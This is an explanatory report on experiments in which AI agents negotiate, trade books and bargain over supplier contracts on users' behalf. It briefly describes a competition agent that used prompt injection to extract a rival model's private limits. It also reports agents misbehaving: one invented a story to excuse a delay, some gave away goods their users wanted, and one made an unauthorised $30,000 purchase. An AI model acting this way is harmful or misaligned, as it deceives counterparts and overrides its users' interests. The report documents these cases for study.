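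The stakes were low, with most items costing less than a restaurant meal, and the people behind the agents were friendly and would meet each other at the exchange. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It warns that companies may behave differently, for example by planting text that tricks an agent into acting against its user. Hostile conditions would probably widen the gap, as dishonest sellers did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

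The experiment also cannot show whether a lead grows, although Anthropic asks whether such advantages might compound existing inequality. Everyone started with the same $100, and no winnings carried over to a later market. In principle, an Opus agent that bought an average item for $2.45 less and resold it for $2.68 more would gain about $5 on each item over an agent with no such edge, and the gains would grow quickly if the money were reinvested. But people were selling things they already owned, and they had a limited supply.

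### Project Swap: trading for someone the agent hardly knows

Project Swap was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought in a book to give away. Loupia (2026) puts the number of participants at 201 in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. A Claude agent then pitched their book on an open trading floor, haggled with other people's agents and made deals. The aim was for everyone to end up with a summer book they would enjoy.

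The agents swapped books, so they had no price to negotiate, and an agent could help its user only by getting a book the user liked better. A swap can benefit both users, as when a crime fan with a cookbook trades with a cook who has a thriller. But users can also compete, because two people who want the same thriller cannot both have it.

Anthropic also asked participants to rank ten books by how much they would like to read them, and compared each ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

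The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about their users and much less to how they traded. The two failings are easy to tell apart when the user's true ranking is available. An agent that accepts the seventh book on its own list while the second is on offer has traded badly. If it gets the top book on its list but the user finds that book dull, the agent traded well but had the wrong information about the user's tastes.

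A rough calculation shows how often bad information can lead to swaps that hurt users. Suppose two agents each think a swap would benefit their user, and each is right 61% of the time. Then both users gain in about 37% of swaps, both lose in about 15%, and one gains while the other loses in the remaining 48%. Real agents should do better, because their mistakes are probably concentrated on books that the user likes about equally, where a wrong choice does little harm.

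The same limit applies to bargaining skill. If an agent's errors are scattered evenly across its list, then at 61% agreement a book three places higher on the agent's list is, on average, only about one place higher on the user's. A more capable negotiator can still get books higher on the agent's list, but the user gains only about a third as many places on average. Missing information therefore reduces the stronger agent's value to its user, and better bargaining doesn't remove the problem, though the stronger agent may still do better than the weaker one.

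Project Deal had already shown signs of this. Its agents also relied on short interviews, and one of them bought the duplicate snowboard. Two agents spent a surprisingly long time arranging a day out with one employee's dog, and the outing did take place. One of those agents knew almost nothing about the life of the person it was playing, and it excused a slow reply with an invented story about moving into a new place.

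### Re-running the book market

The outcome of a single market depends heavily on luck, such as who speaks first or which agent sees an offer. Anthropic therefore re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. Repetition averages out this luck but cannot correct for an unusual set of readers, because the people, their books and their tastes stay the same in every run.

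The re-runs also give better evidence than Project Deal about the effect of instructions, because this time the researchers set the instructions themselves. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. Loupia reports that Opus agents scored 0.12 higher than Haiku agents, while agents with "ruthless" instructions scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones.

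Loupia reports that cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones. They sometimes did so knowingly, so that everyone would get a book, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Financial Times. This is sensible in an office book exchange, but more awkward for an agent that is supposed to represent one person, who may never learn that it gave away something they wanted. Still, judging by the 0.02 gap, users seem to have lost very little from this generosity, at least with books.

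If an agent's model matters more than its negotiating style, people with cheaper agents cannot catch up just by telling them to be tough, and access to better models becomes important. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, whom The Insider also cites, thinks agents could either reduce or increase the existing inequality between negotiators. Good agents could provide skilled negotiation to people who could never afford a professional, but inequality will grow if the strongest models go mainly to wealthy users.

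Giving every agent better information about its user may be easier than giving every user a better model. Asking a few more questions takes little effort, and an agent could check with its user before closing a deal. The agents in Project Deal never checked, and Anthropic stresses that its no-contact rule was not a model for real products. A commercial agent might also know its user's past purchases, which would have been enough to prevent the purchase of the second snowboard. So part of the information problem comes from how Anthropic set up the two markets, and a real service could reduce it.

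The Insider reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers push for a client while staying fair to the other side. The company is considering how insistent its agents should be and when they should ask the user to confirm. One option is for the user to sign a document setting out the agent's powers and limits. Such a document might have stopped the agent that bought a $30,000 speaking slot at Davos, but it would do little to help an agent predict which novel its user would enjoy.

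## Supplier contracts: who creates value and who keeps it

Project Swap's agents struggled because they knew too little about their own users. Business purchasing has a different information gap, since a shop knows better than its supplier how much it is likely to sell. Liang and Xu built their experiment around this gap. One agent buys stock for a shop, another sells it for a supplier, and they bargain over the quantity and the total payment. A poor payment only moves profit from one side to the other, but a wrong quantity shrinks the total profit. The experiment can therefore measure separately how much value a model creates and how much of it the model keeps.

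Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block of 2,160, each model negotiated against itself. Other blocks paired different models or changed what the agents knew or could say.

### One contract in numbers

The supplier makes each unit for $30, and the shop sells it for $60. Unsold units bring in nothing. Demand averages 80 units at a high-demand shop and 40 at a low-demand shop, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The shop knows which type it is, while the supplier knows only that the two types are equally likely.

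For a low-demand shop, an extra unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60, so it is worth making whenever the chance of selling it is at least 50%. The best order is therefore 40 units. Demand will sometimes fall short of that, so the expected revenue is $2,161 rather than the $2,400 from selling all 40. Making the units costs $1,200, which leaves a surplus of $961. If the shop pays the supplier $1,655, the shop makes $506 and the supplier makes $455.

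### How patience divides the money

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational sides would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers and lost something with each round of delay. Each side has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a dollar's value that remains after one more round of waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed next round is worth 90 cents now. A more patient side has a higher factor.

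Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the shop offers first. If the supplier refuses, it makes the next offer and is then in the shop's current position. Let x be the share that goes to whoever makes the offer. The supplier could get x by waiting one round, which is worth 0.9x today, so the shop must offer it 0.9x and keeps the rest. That gives x = 1 − 0.9x, so x is 52.6%. On a surplus of $961, the shop keeps $506 and pays $1,655, as in the contract above.

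The supplier accepts at once, because waiting would gain it nothing. *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates the general result that the two sides agree in the first round and that a side's share rises with its patience. If the supplier's factor fell to 0.4 while the shop's stayed at 0.9, the shop would keep 94%. Patience seems to help in practice too. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

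The shop's private knowledge complicates the calculation, because a high-demand shop might order only 40 units to pass as a low-demand one, hoping to pay less. With both factors at 0.9, pretending earns it $745, less than the $1,137 it would earn from an honest order of 80 units. But if the shop's own factor is 0.4, pretending earns about $390 and honesty about $338. A low-demand shop then has to prove its type by ordering about 38 units, few enough that a high-demand shop would gain nothing by copying it.

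Liang and Xu's benchmark is the outcome for fully rational agents, which they took from a 2015 model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and extended to cases where the shop opens. In this outcome, called a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each side makes its best move given the other's strategy and updates its beliefs from the other's moves. When the shop opens, the two sides settle in round one. When the supplier opens, a high-demand shop accepts, while a low-demand shop refuses and makes a counteroffer that the supplier accepts in round two. Bargaining takes 1.25 rounds on average.

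The agents' instructions included the costs, the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but not what to offer.

### Stronger models waste less

Flagship models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, middle models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. The flagships' loss came entirely from poorly chosen quantities. Baseline models lost about 4 percentage points that way, another 3 to failed negotiations and nearly 2 to deals in which one side lost money.

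The baseline models varied widely around their average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one that can reason before answering, realised 98.7%, the same as Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max. Qwen2.5-14B realised 89.8% and GPT-4o-mini 84.6%.

Loss-making deals follow the same pattern. They made up 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, 0.6% of the middle models' and none of the flagships'. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

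In one case, a low-demand shop offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left it a small profit. In fact, it would only break even if it sold every unit, and its expected loss was $239. The quantity was right, so combined profit was still $961, but the supplier made $1,200. Buyers lost money in 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, probably because a shop has to allow for uncertain demand, while a supplier only has to check that the payment covers its costs.

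A later benchmark also suggests that arithmetic is the problem. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent that follows fixed rules. GPT-4o-mini never broke its price limit when the researchers gave it one, but when it had to work out its profit from resale values, fulfilment costs and overheads, 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks every contract for profit before anyone signs it. This check would cost little and would remove one of the weaker model's most expensive disadvantages.

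### What the extra rounds cost

Negotiations lasted 2.98 rounds on average. Shops that made the first offer usually revealed their type by the quantity they ordered, which averaged about 78 units for high-demand shops and 42 for low-demand ones, but the two sides kept haggling over the price. Suppliers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about halfway between those two quantities and suits neither type of shop.

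Applying the discount factors lowers efficiency from 95.4% to 66.2%, while the benchmark reaches 96.4%. Delay alone eliminates 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides are.

The flagship models' advantage also disappears once delay is taken into account. They took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the baseline models, and their efficiency after discounting was 65.3%, compared with 65.4%. Qwen3-Max was the slowest flagship, at 3.75 rounds, and its efficiency fell to 50.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest efficiency, at 79.3%.

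How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. But if a manager has to approve each counteroffer, two extra rounds could take days. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened its negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and raised its discounted efficiency from 70.7% to 78.5%, with no reliable change in how the surplus was split.

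### A flagship against its smaller sibling

Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini as both buyers and sellers to see who keeps the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer kept 35.2%. The seller's model mattered more. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the buyer kept 52.3%, about 17 points more than when the roles were reversed. Averaged over both roles against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 kept about 59%.

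The table shows how much this is worth to two firms that each buy half the time and sell half the time. The figures are averages of Liang and Xu's undiscounted profits per contract.

| Models in use | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-5-mini | $716 | $716 |
| A uses GPT-5.2, B uses GPT-5-mini | $878 | $621 |
| Both use GPT-5.2 | $767 | $767 |

If firm A upgrades alone, it gains $162 per contract. Of that, $95 comes from firm B and $67 from better contracts. If B then upgrades too, A loses most of its gain, but both firms are still about $51 better off than at the start. In Project Deal, by comparison, prices would barely have changed if everyone had upgraded.

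GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out. Deals took 2.46 rounds on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was the seller.

### Flagships from three makers

Liang and Xu also had the three flagships sell to one another. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, including the earlier self-play results.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
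|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller. Against the other makers' models, it kept an average of 27.3% of the surplus, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Gemini. Swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and 18 between Gemini and Qwen3-Max. The last change was about as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

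Yet Qwen3-Max is also the best buyer, since it got a larger share than the other two models from every seller in the table. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest in mixed pairings, but Gemini's average as a buyer includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, a weak seller, and Qwen3-Max's average does not. Gemini did beat both rivals when the buyer and seller roles are combined, with 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. A firm that only buys might still prefer Qwen3-Max if it can wait, because Qwen3-Max's purchases from the other two models took more than four rounds.

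The transcripts suggest why the models differ. Gemini tended to open by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly just added a margin to its costs.

### Is a better model a better bargainer?

Liang and Xu conclude that a maker's bargaining profile can override capability, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that models of the same tier can differ about as much as models of different tiers. The three models they paired across makers were all flagships, and each realised at least 98% of the surplus in self-play. They never paired a middle or baseline model from one maker with another maker's flagship.

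In one supporting result, with the retail price raised to $120, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned $3,349 per sound deal and GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer is not always better for the firm using it. But each model bargained against itself, so GPT-4o-mini buyers may have earned more only because GPT-4o-mini is also a poor seller.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because all 13 of their models faced the same simulated opponent in the same 1,800 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini captured only 18.9% of the available surplus, less than the 38.7% captured by a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room to concede with each offer. The other models captured between 52% and 69%, and the newer or larger model did not always capture more. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.4%, compared with 66.0% for its successor, Opus 4.7. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters,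 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64%. But GPT-5.5 captured more than GPT-5.4, 60.6% to 53.1%.

Replacing a very weak model therefore brings a large gain, but choosing between strong models by rank or age does not reliably help. Project Deal's result is consistent with this, since it compared a large and a small model from the same maker.

Even a modest bargaining gap can become serious for a firm with fixed costs. Zhang and colleagues also ran negotiations in series, with a merchant's cash carrying over and operating costs due every period. The five strongest models ended with $380 to $443 and never went bankrupt. GPT-4o-mini ended with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. The gap grew because profits accumulated and a weak merchant could not cover its costs. Having more cash did not give the richer merchants better terms.

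### Patience as a setting

Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, and these patience levels strongly affected the split. In self-play, buyers kept 70.9% of the surplus when they were patient and the sellers were not, and 40.2% when the positions were reversed. The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%. For all nine models, the split shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to even than the benchmark.

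According to Liang and Xu, patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But the four factors in that analysis (patience, tier, the shop's demand and who opens) together explain only 15.4% of the variation, of which patience accounts for 13.8 points. The maker was not one of the four factors, so the 90% figure is not evidence that patience matters more than the maker. The pairings between makers allow a better comparison. In those, changing the announced patience moved the buyer's share by about 35 points, while reversing the models moved it by 7 to 18.

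How much a firm loses by waiting depends on things like deadlines and approvals, but the firm can write any discount factor into its agent's instructions. Liang and Xu tested whether it should use the true one. They varied one agent's factor, kept the other's at 0.9, and calculated the firm's profit using its true factor. When the true factor was 0.9, using it was the best setting on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine earned more as buyers when their instructions understated the firm's patience. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers with 0.9 in their instructions.

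This would be harder to exploit in a real negotiation. Liang and Xu gave both agents both discount factors as facts, but a real supplier has little reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry. They also adjusted only one side at a time. If both firms instruct their agents to be very patient, Rubinstein's formula gives a nearly even split, and neither gains much.

### Will the makers' habits last?

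In self-play, buyers kept an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu report that this order holds when the agents can exchange numbers but not messages, but their figures for each model don't fully support this. Without messages, buyers kept an average of 52% with OpenAI's models, 46% with Google's and 67% with Alibaba's, so Google's models favored sellers the most.

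The change came from OpenAI's smaller models. The buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini but barely moved for GPT-5.2. It stayed at about 91% for Qwen3-Max with or without messages, and also without discounting, but was much lower for Alibaba's other two models. The buyer's share therefore seems to depend more on the particular model than on its maker.

Evidence from other games suggests that the behavior of a maker's models can change quickly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A model's maker predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did, yet OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Google's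 rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations of its Flash models. Model size may explain part of OpenAI's fall, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time.

Affonso found, however, that the more cooperative models did not demand less when dividing money, so a maker could change how cooperative a model is without changing how hard it bargains. Similarly, Parikh (2026) found in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the lab that built it.

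Liang and Xu expect differences between makers to persist but say the shares and rankings will need to be measured again as the models change. They advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before letting an agent negotiate. That is practical for a firm that controls both agents, but a firm that buys from many suppliers may not know which models they use.

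## A bargaining tournament, and what prompts and training can do for a weaker model

A firm whose model is weaker than its supplier's can buy a better one, or try to get more out of the one it has with better instructions or further training. Bergemann and colleagues have evidence on both instructions and training. In their simulator, buyer and seller keep their reservation prices secret. They used it to run a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, and then to train two small models.

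Yale almost certainly publicised this tournament in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, without naming the models or the winner. These figures match the tournament's, and four of its five authors work at Yale.

### How the tournament worked

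The items came from Craigslist ads and Amazon price histories, and an agent could look up the highest and lowest past prices of the item it was trading. After the seller named an asking price, the two sides took turns for up to ten rounds.

Agents in the tournament used formal commands to make, accept or refuse offers, and sent chat messages separately. Only a formal offer was binding, so software could calculate each side's gain exactly. In ordinary conversation, "I could maybe do $60" might be an offer or just talk, and Zhu and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to extract the price from the dialogue.

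Every model got the same instructions, which included expert advice to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions and walk away from bad deals. The table covers the 400 items on which a worthwhile trade was possible. The last column, calculated for this report, multiplies each surplus share by the matching deal rate and averages the two roles, so failing to close deals lowers an agent's result.

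| Model | Share kept as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share kept as seller | Deals closed as seller | Captured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 38% |

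o3 kept the largest share and also closed the most deals, in both roles. In Zhu and colleagues' game it had closed fewer deals than average, so its willingness to settle seems to depend on the set-up, perhaps including the advice in the prompt.

These averages understate the gap between individual models because they include each model's games against itself and against strong rivals. Averaged over both roles, o3 kept 68% to 71% of the surplus in its deals with each of the three weaker models, but only 52% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the bike with a $40 surplus, a 70% share gives o3's user $28 and the other side $12. Liang and Xu found a smaller gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, with the stronger model keeping about 59%.

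Sellers kept 63% of the surplus on average, an advantage that Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the seller's right to name the first price.

o3 also profited from trades that should never have happened. In the 200 cases where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, o3 as buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. o3 never sold at a loss in these cases. Such a deal destroys value as well as moving it. If a seller who needs $90 lets a bike go for $75 to a buyer who values it at $80, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15.

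### Charging each buyer a different price

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate of any seller.

To illustrate with those two averages, suppose the seller's minimum for the bike is $40. It opens at 3.04 × $40 = $121.60, a margin of $81.60. The first concession leaves 45% of that margin, or $36.72, so the next price is $76.72. Each further concession also leaves 45% of the remaining margin, giving prices of $56.52 and $47.44. Suppose also that three buyers with different limits each accept the first price they can afford.

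| Buyer's limit | Price paid | Seller's gain | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $76.72 | $36.72 | 92% |
| $60 | $56.52 | $16.52 | 83% |
| $50 | $47.44 | $7.44 | 74% |

The seller gains $60.68 from the three sales. With a single fixed price it could gain at most $40, either by charging $80 and selling one bike or by charging $60 and selling two. It gains more through *price discrimination*, charging each buyer close to the most that buyer would pay. The seller finds each buyer's limit by lowering its offers.

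The scheme fails if buyers wait. If the buyer with the $80 limit holds out for the fourth price, it pays $47.44 and keeps 81% of the surplus. So an o3 seller's earnings depend heavily on the buyer's agent. The o3 seller kept 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against another o3, with the same items and reservation prices. Textbook price discrimination charges the most to the people who value the item most, and this scheme also charges more to people with weaker agents.

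The high opening price probably hurts the buyer partly by raising its first counteroffer. Flash's first counteroffer was, on average across all its opponents, 37% below the asking price. A buyer that always countered at that discount would answer $121.60 with about $77, nearly its whole $80 budget, but would answer a more ordinary opening price of $80, twice the cost, with about $50.

Flash was also the fastest buyer to concede, giving up 67% of its remaining room per round, compared with 47% for o3, and it had the shortest negotiations. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals.

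The tournament had only five models, so it does not prove that a high opening price wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with an ordinary opening price and the slowest concessions of any seller, which got it good prices but lost it some deals. The tournament does show that advice alone does not equalise the models, because all five received the same advice to open aggressively and only o3 opened at three times its cost.

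### Training a small model by example and by reward

To test whether training could close the gap, Bergemann and colleagues used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain.

Training began with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. DeepSeek-R1 negotiated against copies of itself in the simulator, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce its moves. *Reinforcement learning* followed, in which a model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Each Qwen model made eight attempts at every practice negotiation against GPT-4.1, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

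The maximum score was 2.5 points. A model could earn half a point each for correctly formatted commands, commands that ran without errors, and consistent offers. The rest of the score, up to one point, was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

The researchers then tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the training. The table shows how much of the available surplus each model captured, again calculated as surplus share times deal rate.

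| Model and role | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 15.7% | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 7.4% | 28.6% | 8.1% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 26.0% | 42.5% | 24.8% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 17.4% | 36.6% | 17.9% |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.7% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 12.3% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 28.6% | 39.8% |
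| 14B seller | o3-mini | 31.4% | 25.0% | 36.1% |

Imitation helped a great deal in six of the eight rows, and the gains held up against the unfamiliar o3-mini. They were large enough to matter compared with a change of model. On the same 400 items, GPT-4.1 captured 37.0% when buying from a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 22.9% when buying from GPT-4.1. The trained 8-billion-parameter buyer captured 35.2%, nearly matching GPT-4.1 and easily beating Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions had included the experts' advice before training too, so it learned something from the examples that it had not learned from the advice.

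The 8B model seems to have learned a way of bargaining rather than a set of prices. Among the buyers with the lowest reservation prices, its share of the surplus in deals with o3-mini rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after imitation.

The 14B seller is the exception, because after imitation it conceded so little that it closed only 49% of the worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%. It took a larger share of each deal but captured less in total. GPT-4.1 lost more as the buyer, and its share of the available surplus fell from 59% to 21%.

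Reinforcement learning then erased nearly all of the gains from imitation. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. Walking away always scores zero for profit, while almost any deal scores above zero, so the model learns to make deals. A sale at a loss scores the same zero as a sensible refusal. In cases with no worthwhile trade, the 8B seller sold at a loss to o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

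This explanation fits the 14B seller, which went back to closing nearly every deal, but not the 8B buyer. After reinforcement learning, that buyer closed 70% of its deals with GPT-4.1, down from 86%, and its share of each deal fell by half, so training lowered the profit it was meant to raise. Format and consistency made up 1.5 of the 2.5 points, which may be part of the reason. The experiment was a pilot with one practice opponent, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losses and a wider range of opponents.

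Reinforcement learning has worked well for training bargaining agents in narrower settings. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Etan Green and Barry Plunkett, who trained neural networks on records of eBay haggling. The trained buyers outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

### A competition between prompts

Writing a better prompt costs far less than training a model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested how much a prompt can do for a negotiating agent. People from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions, and OpenAI provided access to its models.

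Walsh describes the tournament in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Entrants refined their prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp, then tested them on an unfamiliar case. The finished agents met in a round-robin covering the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The tournament included more than 180,000 negotiations. The organisers measured how much value an agent created jointly with its counterpart, how much it claimed for itself, what impression it made and how efficiently it negotiated.

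Warm agents generally beat cold ones. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

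The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before it spoke. Its author told it to analyse its role and goals, weigh the importance of each issue and set its walk-away point.

One of the best agents at claiming value used *prompt injection*, slipping instructions to the other model into ordinary messages to try to make it reveal private information. A seller that learns the buyer's limit is $80 can immediately ask for $79, instead of lowering its price over a series of offers as o3 did. The strongest current models would probably refuse such instructions, but the cheaper ones in Chen and colleagues' tests were still easy to fool.

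The finding about warmth needs some care because entrants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other respects. The assessment also counted the impression an agent made on its counterpart, which favors friendly agents by design. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

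The result is consistent with o3's success in the tournament, because asking a high price is different from being hostile. o3 asked for a lot and then conceded quickly, which kept buyers negotiating. Therapist 2.0 was friendly but still greedy. Angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* also hardly ever reached a deal.

### Why prompts mattered less in Anthropic's markets

The competition suggests that people can gain a lot by writing good prompts for their agents. So does a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. People wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other, even though the agents ran on similar software, because differences between people carried over into the prompts.

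In Anthropic's markets, however, the model mattered more than the instructions, and asking for tough bargaining made little difference. Several differences in design could explain the contrast.

The largest difference is probably how much the instructions varied. MIT's entrants wrote complete strategies, including preparation steps and attacks on the other model. Project Deal's volunteers only mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. In Project Swap, according to Loupia, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half had the additional task of seeing that everyone got a book. A change that small leaves most of an agent's behavior the same.

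MIT's entrants also practised and revised, which Anthropic's volunteers could not do. They were trying to win a contest, whereas Anthropic's agents represented colleagues selling unwanted belongings.

MIT's competition compared prompts, so its results cannot show whether a good prompt on a weak model beats a poor prompt on a strong one. Anthropic could make that comparison in its re-runs of Project Swap, but only for the instructions it tried. A study that gave NegoMate's prompt to Haiku and a one-line prompt to Opus would help answer the question.

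Prompts may also lose value as models improve. NegoMate needed an instruction to reason step by step, which many newer models do without being asked. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *PieArena* that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training, so an ordinary user's tactical advice may add little.

Facts and numbers can affect a bargain more than instructions about tone. The announced patience levels in Liang and Xu's experiment moved the split by about 35 points, far more than any request to be tough did in Anthropic's markets. A user with a cheap model would do well to give it an accurate walk-away price, and the reasons for it, before adjusting its tone.

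### Simple programs that bargain well

An agent can also bargain well without a language model. Qian and colleagues compared language models, 216 people and a purpose-built program in a trading game for three players. Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other color. On a turn, a player offers chips of one color for chips of another. If both other players accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

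The program is a *Bayesian agent*, which assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities as it sees which offers they accept. It picks the offer with the highest expected gain.

Suppose the agent values red chips at 90 cents. If it offers three greens for two reds, it pays 75 cents per red. At least one of the two opponents would accept about 92% of the time, but the agent would gain only 15 cents a chip, or 14 cents on average after accounting for refusals. If it offers one green for one red, it pays 50 cents. That offer would succeed only 69% of the time, but it would gain 40 cents a chip, or about 28 cents on average. If both opponents refuse, the agent learns that each of them values reds at 50 cents or more, and it can do better next time.

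The program therefore made selfish offers, and many were refused. Groups of three such agents still realised between 74% and 80% of the possible gains. In the version with three colors, groups of GPT-4o agents realised 62% and groups of people 59%. GPT-4o's offers were cautious and generous, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

Qian and colleagues never put different kinds of agent in the same group. These percentages therefore measure efficiency, and we can't tell from them how the program would fare against GPT-4o. The game also suited the program, which knew the exact range from which the players' values came. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades.

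Programs that barely concede can do well in direct bargaining against language models, since an agent that expects its counterpart to meet it halfway is easy to exploit. A heuristic strategy called Tough has exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, while o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit.

But simple rules do not always work. The fixed-concession program in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark beat only GPT-4o-mini. It followed its schedule whatever the other side did, while the Bayesian agent learned from every refusal.

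## Auctions and exchanges: how trading rules limit skill

In haggling, the two sides settle the price through a series of offers, and each offer gives the more capable agent a chance to gain something. An auction or exchange sets rules in advance for who may bid, who wins and what the winner pays. Some of these rules leave a more capable agent almost no room to use its skill.

### Two sealed auctions

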